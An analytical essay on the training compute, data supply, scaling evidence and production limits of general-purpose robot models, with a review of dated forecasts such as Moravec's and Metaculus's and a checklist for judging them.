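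There seems to be no similar count for 2026, and developers now publish hours of data more often than FLOP. General-purpose models have also started to control robots directly. 易玉琴 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 robot benchmark, though each decision took 18.56 seconds. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, the training compute for a robot controlled this way includes all the compute used to train the frontier model, so the 1% figure applies only to models built for robots.

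### Why robot models use so little

Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of robot data is a major reason robot models are trained with little compute. It bases this mostly on the opinions of robotics experts, and says hardware constraints may also play a part. Compute could also be low because budgets are small, or because the model has to fit on a robot.

Small budgets are a poor explanation for why the largest companies train robot models with so little computing power. Nvidia trained GR00T N1 with about 50,000 H100-hours, according to *Training Data for GR00T N1*, a page by Claru, which sells robot data. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $100,000. Nvidia used up to 1,024 GPUs, which could do that much computing in about two days. Epoch AI points out that many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger frontier models. University groups are more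 likely to be short of chips.

An onboard computer limits a model's number of parameters, but a developer can still use more compute by training a small model on more data. If software turns each camera image into 256 tokens and uses five images a second from each of three cameras, an hour of recording yields about 14 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, a model with 4 billion parameters, about the size of π0.5, would need 7 million hours of recordings to reach 1% of frontier compute. No known robot dataset is that large, so the model's size limits training compute mainly because data is also scarce.

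*EgoScale* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a data limit. It trained robot models on different amounts of video recorded by people wearing head-mounted cameras. With 1,000 to 2,000 hours, the error on new video first fell, then levelled off or rose, because the models were memorising their examples. After that point, more compute did not help without more data. With 10,000 to 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training. Repeating the same recordings helps only for a while, and *Mind to Hand* (2025) predicted its robot model's error well with a formula that gives each repetition less value than the last.

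Model size may matter more as datasets grow. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If that pattern is general, the robot's computer could still limit a developer who has enough data.

### How much data there is

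The largest datasets are recordings of people rather than robots. The people wear cameras or gloves, or work with handheld grippers that resemble a robot's. In teleoperation, the older method, a person controls a real robot remotely while software records the robot's camera images and joint movements.

| Dataset or model | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA (January 2026) | 20,000 | Nine types of robot |
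| GR00T 2, robot data (November 2026) | 23,500 | Teleoperated robots |
| DreamDojo | 44,000 | First-person video of people |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | Over 100,000 | People using handheld grippers |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | People using wearable devices |
| GR00T 2, human video (November 2026) | 402,730 | People with head cameras |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 | People using wearable devices |
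| Human-1M (November 2026) | 1 million | People with head cameras and hand tracking |

The figures come from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) for LingBot-VLA, Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) for GR00T 2, and VentureBeat for DreamDojo. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes Human-1M, a tenth of which Nvidia has released. The rows overlap because Nvidia used some of the same video for GR00T 2.

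How a million hours of three-camera video compares with a language model's training text depends on the unit. In hours, the video is far smaller, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 775 million hours to read the example model's 15.5 trillion tokens. At the token rate above, the video comes to 14 trillion tokens, almost as many as the text. In bytes, the video is about 100 times larger than the text.

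Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so counting a video's tokens or bytes overstates how much a robot can learn from it. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every new web page gave language models something new. The thousandth recording of someone folding the same shirt probably adds very little. Generalist AI found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the number of hours. Developers of language models have far more varied material in reserve. Potter (2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text in *How to Train Your Robot* and says robotics has no equivalent stock.

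### Storing a million hours

With three cameras at 5 megabits per second each, the space needed is

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 5 megabits ÷ 8 = 6.75 PB.

The recordings fit on 225 hard disks of 30 TB each. At an assumed $30 per terabyte, the disks cost about $200,000, or 20 cents per hour of recording. Paying people $15 an hour to make the recordings costs $15 million, about 75 times as much. Solid-state drives, at 16 times the price of hard disks, would cost $3.2 million, about a fifth of the wages.

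Teleoperation widens the gap because each operator also needs a robot. Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. If a quarter are, wages alone come to $60 per hour of useful recordings.

Some real datasets take up more space. Generalist AI mentions "dozens of Petabytes" for GEN-0. If that means at least 24 PB for 270,000 hours, each hour takes at least 89 GB, or 13 times as much as in the example, though the figure may refer to data before compression. Storing a million hours at 89 GB each would take about $2.7 million worth of hard disks. Generalist AI was collecting 10,000 hours a week. At 89 GB per hour, uploading this would take a steady 12 gigabits per second, and the company had new internet lines laid for its uploads.

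O'Shei writes that collecting this much data with teleoperated robots would take decades, which is true for ten or twenty robots. A thousand robots, each recording eight hours a day, would collect a million hours in about four months. At $2 per H100-hour, Grok 4's training would have cost nearly $500 million, so a company that can spend that much on training could afford the operators. The data shortage therefore depends partly on how much developers will spend before they know whether it will pay off. Variety is harder to buy, because a thousand robots in one warehouse would produce much less useful data than one robot in each of a thousand homes.

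### Learning from video of people

Video of people is cheaper because it needs no robot, but it does not include motor commands. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents another collection of first-person work videos, lists several ways to train without them. Software can learn a code for the change between consecutive frames and treat it as the missing command, or the model can learn to predict later frames. Software can also track the hands and translate their movements into the robot's.

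Adapting what a model learns from human hands to a particular robot still requires a little robot data. For EgoScale, researchers combined 20,854 hours of human video with about 50 hours from people whose gloves and cameras matched the robot's layout, plus 4 hours from the robot itself. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that the robot's hand was similar to a human hand, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for very different hands.

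In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to robot data helped only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

Labelling is the main source of extra computation. Xiaomi (2026) found it infeasible to label 100,000 hours of clips by hand, so it used a vision-language model to describe each clip. If that model is the same size as the robot model and processes the data once, labelling takes about a third as much arithmetic as one pass of training.

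Training on ordinary web video would take much more hardware. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, about 10 trillion seconds of it exist. At 5 megabits per second, that would fill around 200,000 hard disks. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of it, at five frames per second and 256 tokens per frame, would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as training Grok 4. But most web video doesn't show useful hand movements. Keeping only the best 1% would reduce the requirements to about 2,000 disks and less than twice the example model's compute.

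### Simulation

Simulated robots can practise without operators, and developers can run many copies at once. NVIDIA generated 750,000 simulated movements in 11 hours, which it equates to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. At that rate, the same computers could produce the equivalent of a million hours in about 70 days. Adding accelerators would shorten the time, so developers who are short of data can generate more by using more computing power. Simulation also needs less storage, because software can discard simulated data after training on it.

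An hour of simulated data is less useful than an hour of real data because simulators reproduce contact, friction and soft materials imperfectly, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may fail on the real task. Simulation has worked best for walking and balance, but Docca (2026) says in the Nvidia announcement *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use it for aligning gears and connecting cables. Vedder expects robot training to follow the same order as language model training, with imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which robots would do in simulation. That second stage could use almost any amount of compute if developers can build enough realistic and varied scenes.

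### Video models

A video model predicts how a scene will continue. Developers can use it to generate training examples or make it part of a robot's controller. NVIDIA says it trained its Cosmos models on millions of hours of real-world data. The largest took about as much compute to train as the example model.

Generating video can take even more computing power. A video model with 7 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2,800 H100s for 60 days, to produce a million hours of three-camera footage at the token rate above, refining every frame in 30 steps. Training a robot model of the same size once on that footage would take a tenth as much. Accelerators therefore become the limit sooner with video generation than with any of the other substitutes. The quality of the footage also depends on how accurately the video model reproduces physics, and a robot trained on impossible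 movements may learn to attempt them.

Nvidia's GR00T 2, built on Cosmos, predicts the next few seconds of video and the robot's movements together. This lets it learn from videos of people that have no motor commands, without generating a separate dataset. Predicting video on the robot itself is demanding, so Nvidia made a smaller version for humanoids, which Infobae says takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on a Jetson Thor.

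### How performance grows with data

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its training grows. It is usually a power law:

error = (constant ÷ amount of data)^exponent

For language models, an early estimate of the exponent was 0.076, meaning that ten times the data reduces the error by 16%. For robots, Lin and colleagues found exponents of 0.45 to 0.84, or a reduction of 64–86% (cited in Sartor and Thompson, 2024, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*). The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues trained each model for a single task and measured data by the number of new objects and places instead of by hours.

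Sartor and Thompson analyzed 327 papers and concluded that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But only 13% of the papers tested scaling at all, and only one varied compute, so the evidence is thinner than a review of 327 papers would suggest. Sartor and Thompson also accepted tests with just three data points. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable parameters, so it can fit almost any steady trend through three points exactly.

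Tests on real robots in 2026 used much more data.

| Test | Growth in training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Task completion rose from 30% to 71% |
| UniWAM | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data | Task completion rose from 35% to 67% |
| GE-Act 2.0 | 300 to 30,000 hours of mixed data | Success rose from 17% to 44% |
| GR00T 2 | From none to all of its human video | Score on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% |

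Task completion includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is usually higher than the success rate. Reports disagree about whether GR00T 2's score measures task completion or success rate. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) calls it a success rate, while 易玉琴 calls it a measure of progress.

None of these tests showed a clear ceiling, but the trends can't continue unchanged. EgoScale's task completion rose by about 32 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data. At that rate it would reach 100% at roughly 170,000 hours, so the curve has to flatten by around that point. The last few percentage points, which matter most in a factory or a home, may need much more data than the first fifty.

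### Unfamiliar tasks

Most scaling results come from tasks that the model has practised, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would handle a new one. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) provides a stronger test because its model received no extra training for the tasks. The success rate rose by about 10 percentage points between 300 and 5,000 hours of data and by another 17 between 5,000 and 30,000, but even the best version failed more than half the time. The paper did not keep compute equal between versions, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

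GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts on 50 tasks that the robot had never practised. One demonstration per task raised that to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. But Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those where the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The 95% is therefore almost no evidence of how many new tasks a robot could learn this way. The choice of tasks probably also inflates the 40%.

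Xiaomi tested its model in unfamiliar homes, on tasks such as putting shoes in a cabinet. Success rose as the training data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours and the model from 2 to 10 billion parameters, according to 三北 (2026) in *小米扔深水炸弹*. A new home is an easier test than a new task because the task stays the same.

Much less is known about model size and compute than about data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites one driving study which found that the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. For robot arms and hands, it reports no established rule for the best model size and no dependable link between prediction error and task success, so a forecaster can't yet calculate how many FLOP a robot would need to reach a given success rate.

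More varied data may not make robots much more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that most scaling research has aimed to help robots handle more objects and places, while a robot's precision still depends on its manipulation data.

Reliability on a single task has improved quickly. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the results it gives for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task. It also used reinforcement learning and better software, so the gain over GEN-0 can't be credited to data alone. Generalist AI says some other tasks did not reach 99%.

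## Judging forecasts of general-purpose robots

The oldest way to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive is to estimate when a computer small and cheap enough for a robot will match the human brain. This method ignores training data. Computers have now reached the speed required by the best-known forecast of this kind, but general-purpose robots have not arrived.

### When computers match brains

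The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. His argument has six steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
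4. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). If each stores one byte, that makes 100 million megabytes, or 100 TB.
5. Computers this powerful will be cheap in the 2020s, because computing power per dollar is doubling every year.
6. Capable programs appear once researchers have powerful enough machines.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are rough. The third step assumes that the whole brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Even the size ratio is uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as under a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, which allows a ratio as low as 30,000.

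Moravec also compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with that of a chess computer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures agree only if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and Moravec gives no separate evidence for that fraction. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of the brain's power, written up in 1974, that was a hundred times lower.

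Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compared several methods of estimating this. One scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, as Moravec did. Another calculates the most computing that the brain's energy supply could physically support. Carlsmith relied most on a third, which counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. A program that works differently from the brain might need much less.

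The table compares both estimates with Nvidia's Jetson Thor, an onboard computer for robots. An instruction and a FLOP are different units, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

| | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁴ | 100 TB |
| Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | No estimate |
| Jetson Thor at 16 bits | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.128 TB |
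| Jetson Thor at 4 bits | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.128 TB |

Moravec's forecast of computing speed was therefore about right, but he overestimated memory. Thor has about 800 times less than the 100 TB he thought a brain needs. He had observed that computers of every era had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and he expected robots to keep that ratio. At its 4-bit speed, Thor has about 8,000 times less memory than the ratio implies. At September 2026 chip prices, 100 TB of DRAM would cost about $2.4 million. Four hard disks could store as much for a few thousand dollars, but reading them would take about a day.

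A shortage of onboard memory does not explain the lack of human-level robots, though. Five GB300 racks have about 100 TB of HBM and far more computing speed than the top of Carlsmith's range. A laboratory could control a robot from those racks over a cable, but nobody has built a robot with human abilities that way. This is evidence mainly against Moravec's sixth step, that capable programs soon follow the hardware.

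Carlsmith warned that his estimates covered only running a system, and that creating the software might be very hard. Training one image classifier, for example, took about a billion times as many operations as classifying a single image with it. Moravec foresaw that large computers at a factory would train the programs and that robots would run copies, but he did not estimate how much data the training would need.

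Moravec's forecast has not failed yet, because he expected the hardware in the 2020s. He compared progress in AI to a flood rising over a landscape, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks, and expected the water to cover them within another half century. His later article, *Rise of the Robots*, predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence in 2050. Anyone who cites him as predicting human-like robots in the 2020s has confused the two dates.

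### What robots can do

Success on real tasks is better evidence of how close robots are than a comparison with brains. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, graded 14 tasks on a five-step scale:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but with severe restrictions.
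- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task for real, in a few places or under restrictions.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

Navigation ranked ahead of object handling. Robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect underwater structures, partly because a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Object-handling tasks range over nearly the whole scale.

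| Task | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% success, according to roboticists |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Inserting a key or other small object | Significant limits in lab | About 52% on average over a set of difficult tasks that included using a key |
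| Cleaning a kitchen after cooking | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole job |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |

If failures are independent, a robot that folds 95% of garments correctly has only a 36% chance of folding 20 in a row without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%. Some mistakes in cooking are more serious than a crumpled shirt because they cannot be undone.

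Uniform objects make high reliability much easier. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection. These results are good evidence that robots can fold towels reliably in a laundry, but little evidence that they can do the same with a basket of mixed clothes.

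Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations use a robot that developers trained for that task in that setting. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in homes it had not seen, though often not at the first attempt. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Harder kinds of transfer, such as using an unfamiliar appliance or washing dishes with dried food on them, remain untested.

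Without transfer, training would make a household robot expensive even if the robot itself were cheap. Physical Intelligence collected just under nine hours of data for most of the difficult tasks in the table's key-insertion row. If each home needed nine hours of data for each of 50 chores, recording all 450 hours at $15 an hour would cost almost $7,000 per home. Rivière and Denain think that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000. The training would add about a third to that price.

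They regard speed as a smaller problem, because a robot that is 3 to 10 times slower than a person can work 20 hours a day. The longer day makes up for only part of the difference. At a fifth of human speed, 20 hours of work equals four hours of a person's, or half a shift. That is fine at home while the owner is out, but a factory would need two such robots to do the work of one person's daily shift.

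### Results since the February review

Later results have improved more on practised tasks, where Generalist AI's GEN-1 averaged 99%, than on new ones, where Nvidia's GR00T 2 managed 40%.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that humanoid robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. AI agents, which work in software, fail in roughly one of three attempts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. An average over household tasks also depends on which tasks the test includes, so a robot that folds T-shirts well but cannot cook could score high or low.

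General-purpose language models may help with transfer. Anthropic tested them as supervisors that judge whether a movement proposed by a robot's vision-language-action model will fail. Early supervisors greatly reduced the robot model's performance, while the best current ones recover most of it. The robot model still performs better unsupervised on tasks it can do alone, but the strongest supervisors help somewhat on tasks it can't. This suggests that large models could be useful for planning unfamiliar jobs.

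### Computing for a fleet

If the skills arrive, a forecaster also has to ask how many robots the world's chips could support. By Epoch AI's estimate, the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could write 6 billion tokens per second with a model the size of the example model and inputs of 25,000 tokens, or 0.5 billion with inputs of 128,000. Suppose each robot has a planner in a data center that writes 35 tokens per second without pausing:

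- at 25,000 tokens, 6 billion ÷ 35 ≈ 170 million robots
- at 128,000 tokens, 0.5 billion ÷ 35 ≈ 14 million robots

The right figure depends mostly on how much video the robots send. Three cameras at five images a second, with 256 tokens per image, produce 3,840 tokens per second, or 110 for every token the planner writes. This ratio is close to the one in the 128,000-token case, and the video would fill a 128,000-token context in 33 seconds. A robot that sends three images every five seconds produces about 154 tokens per second, so the higher figure is a better guide for it.

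Both figures assume that robots get all of these racks. But the racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the total is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, none of which are in this count. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the 14 million would become a billion in about three and a half years.

Robots that run their models on board need memory instead of data-center tokens. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that the world can make about 40 exabytes (EB) of DRAM in 2026, or 40 million terabytes. The table assumes 128 GB per robot, the amount in the largest Thor module.

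| Number of robots | DRAM they need | Compared with output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.128 EB | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.28 EB | 3% |
| 1 billion | 128 EB | 3.2 years' output |

A million robots would hardly affect the memory market, but a billion would need a large share of its output for years, though smaller models would reduce the amount needed. With 32 GB each, as in the planned Jetson T3000, a billion robots would need 32 EB, or 80% of one year's output. TrendForce expects DRAM capacity to grow by 10–15% a year. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts a 50% increase over 2026–28, which is at or above the top of that range.

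But if every robot needed 100 TB of DRAM, as Moravec's estimate implies, the world's entire output in 2026 would be enough for only 400,000 robots. A forecast of a large fleet therefore depends on how small a capable robot model can be, which nobody knows yet.

### Building the robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they warn against relying on it. The starting number is tiny, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work.

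Instead, they looked at how past emergencies accelerated the production of complicated goods. American tank production, for example, was growing 2.6-fold a year before the emergency and 4.5-fold a year after it began. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. Across all their cases the range was wider, from 1.2 times for small drones in the Ukraine war to almost 5 times for American synthetic rubber.

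They then checked which parts would run out and found that most would not. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and their standard humanoid uses six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. A second type, with 2 million made a year and four used per robot, gives the same limit. Both limits assume that no other industry buys reducers.

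More dexterous robots would lower that limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if the industry moved to such designs, each robot could need three times as many reducers. Current supply would then be enough for fewer than 170,000 humanoids a year. But reducer factories don't need clean rooms and work to far looser tolerances than chip factories, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They think it could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand is strong.

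New robot factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space (roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas) and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The table gives yearly production rates for the end of 2030, assuming demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Harder but plausible |
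|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

On these figures, robot production would limit the number of humanoids in 2030 well before computing did. Ten million humanoids with 128 GB each would need about 3% of 2026's DRAM output, and even the lower token estimate would be enough for 14 million planners. At 10 million a year, building a billion humanoids would take a century, so any forecast of a billion depends on much faster growth after 2030.

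Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which could provide that growth. They also assume the surge in demand. If robots are still unreliable outside their training conditions at the end of 2027, the surge and all the production figures come later.

### What the dated forecasts predict

Many robot forecasts disagree because they predict different events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general AI system". In 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with dates. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in a 2025 essay how many robots car factories could make if they were converted. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers robots that build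 more robots and factories.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes language, mathematics and video-game tests, with no robot | August 2028, as of July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a detailed model car | October 2032, as of July 2026 |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, and he hoped by 2040 |
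| Todd | Converted car factories make about a billion humanoids a year | Within about five years of an all-out effort |
| Forethought | Robots and their factories double about once a year | After AI can do all mental work |
| Denain and Rivière | Factories make 5–10 million humanoids a year | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |

The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart. The robot test probably accounts for much of the gap, since language models have improved quickly on written tests. But the gap is not only the time robotics will need to catch up with language models, because the second question also has a longer conversation test and harder tests of knowledge and programming. Neither date depends on the supply of robot parts or onboard computers, because one robot in a laboratory is enough.

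Brooks expects hands to limit general-purpose robots. He has argued that people rely heavily on touch when they handle objects, and that developers who train robots mainly on video leave out touch data. More accelerators would not supply that data.

Recent demonstrations count partly against him. The designer of a test for humanoids told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using vision alone. However, they succeeded only about half the time on average across such tasks, so touch may still matter for a hand reliable enough to sell.

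Todd bases the limit on how much existing industry could switch to making robots. The world makes roughly 90 million cars a year, and a humanoid weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car, so the same weight of output would be well over a billion robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car plant makes about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year and that a humanoid plant could make 0.09 robots. If that held for all car factories, converting them would produce far fewer robots, about 80 million a year. Reaching a billion would require more than ten times that output per square foot. It would also require 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world could supply, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids.

 

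Forethought's date depends on how long robots and factories take to double their own number, and it becomes a calendar date only when combined with a date for AI that can do all mental work. A doubling time of a year isn't directly comparable with the six months that Denain and Rivière found for humanoids, because they counted robots from a tiny base that existing suppliers could serve, while Forethought includes the machines and factories that make the robots.

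### A checklist

These questions find most of the problems in a forecast of general-purpose robots:

1. What must the robot do, and how often must it succeed?
2. Does the forecast require one demonstration, a product on sale or a large fleet?
3. Does the date depend on some earlier event, such as human-level AI or a surge in demand?
4. Where does the model run, and does that computer have enough memory and bandwidth as well as enough FLOP/s?
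5. Has a robot done anything similar with new objects, in new places or on new tasks?
6. If the forecast requires many robots, which part or material runs out first?

Metaculus forecasts that the first general AI system will arrive in October 2032. The test requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, but it is much easier than it sounds because one successful demonstration is enough. If the kit takes 200 steps and the robot completes each with 98% reliability, it will finish about one attempt in 57 without a mistake. A laboratory could therefore pass this test by repeating it until an attempt succeeded, even though the robot would be too unreliable to sell.

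The forecast states no condition for its date, and the AI model can run in a data center. Delays matter little because the parts of a model car stay in place while the robot waits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over 18 seconds per decision on a robot benchmark, so 1,000 decisions would take about five hours. Onboard memory, the DRAM shortage and the supply of reducers therefore hardly matter to this forecast.

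The fifth question is the hard one. The closest task in Rivière and Denain's review is probably assembling flat-pack furniture. They put it in the lowest grade, and tool use and varied parts are still unproven. A model car has smaller parts and needs more precision. Six years is a long time at the recent pace of progress, so one success by 2032 is plausible. A better sign of progress towards that would be a robot that assembles several kinds of furniture it has never seen, including putting in the screws.

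Even if the forecast comes true on time, general-purpose robots could still be years away. They would also need to work reliably in unfamiliar homes, respond quickly enough around people, and be mass-produced, none of which the Metaculus question tests.
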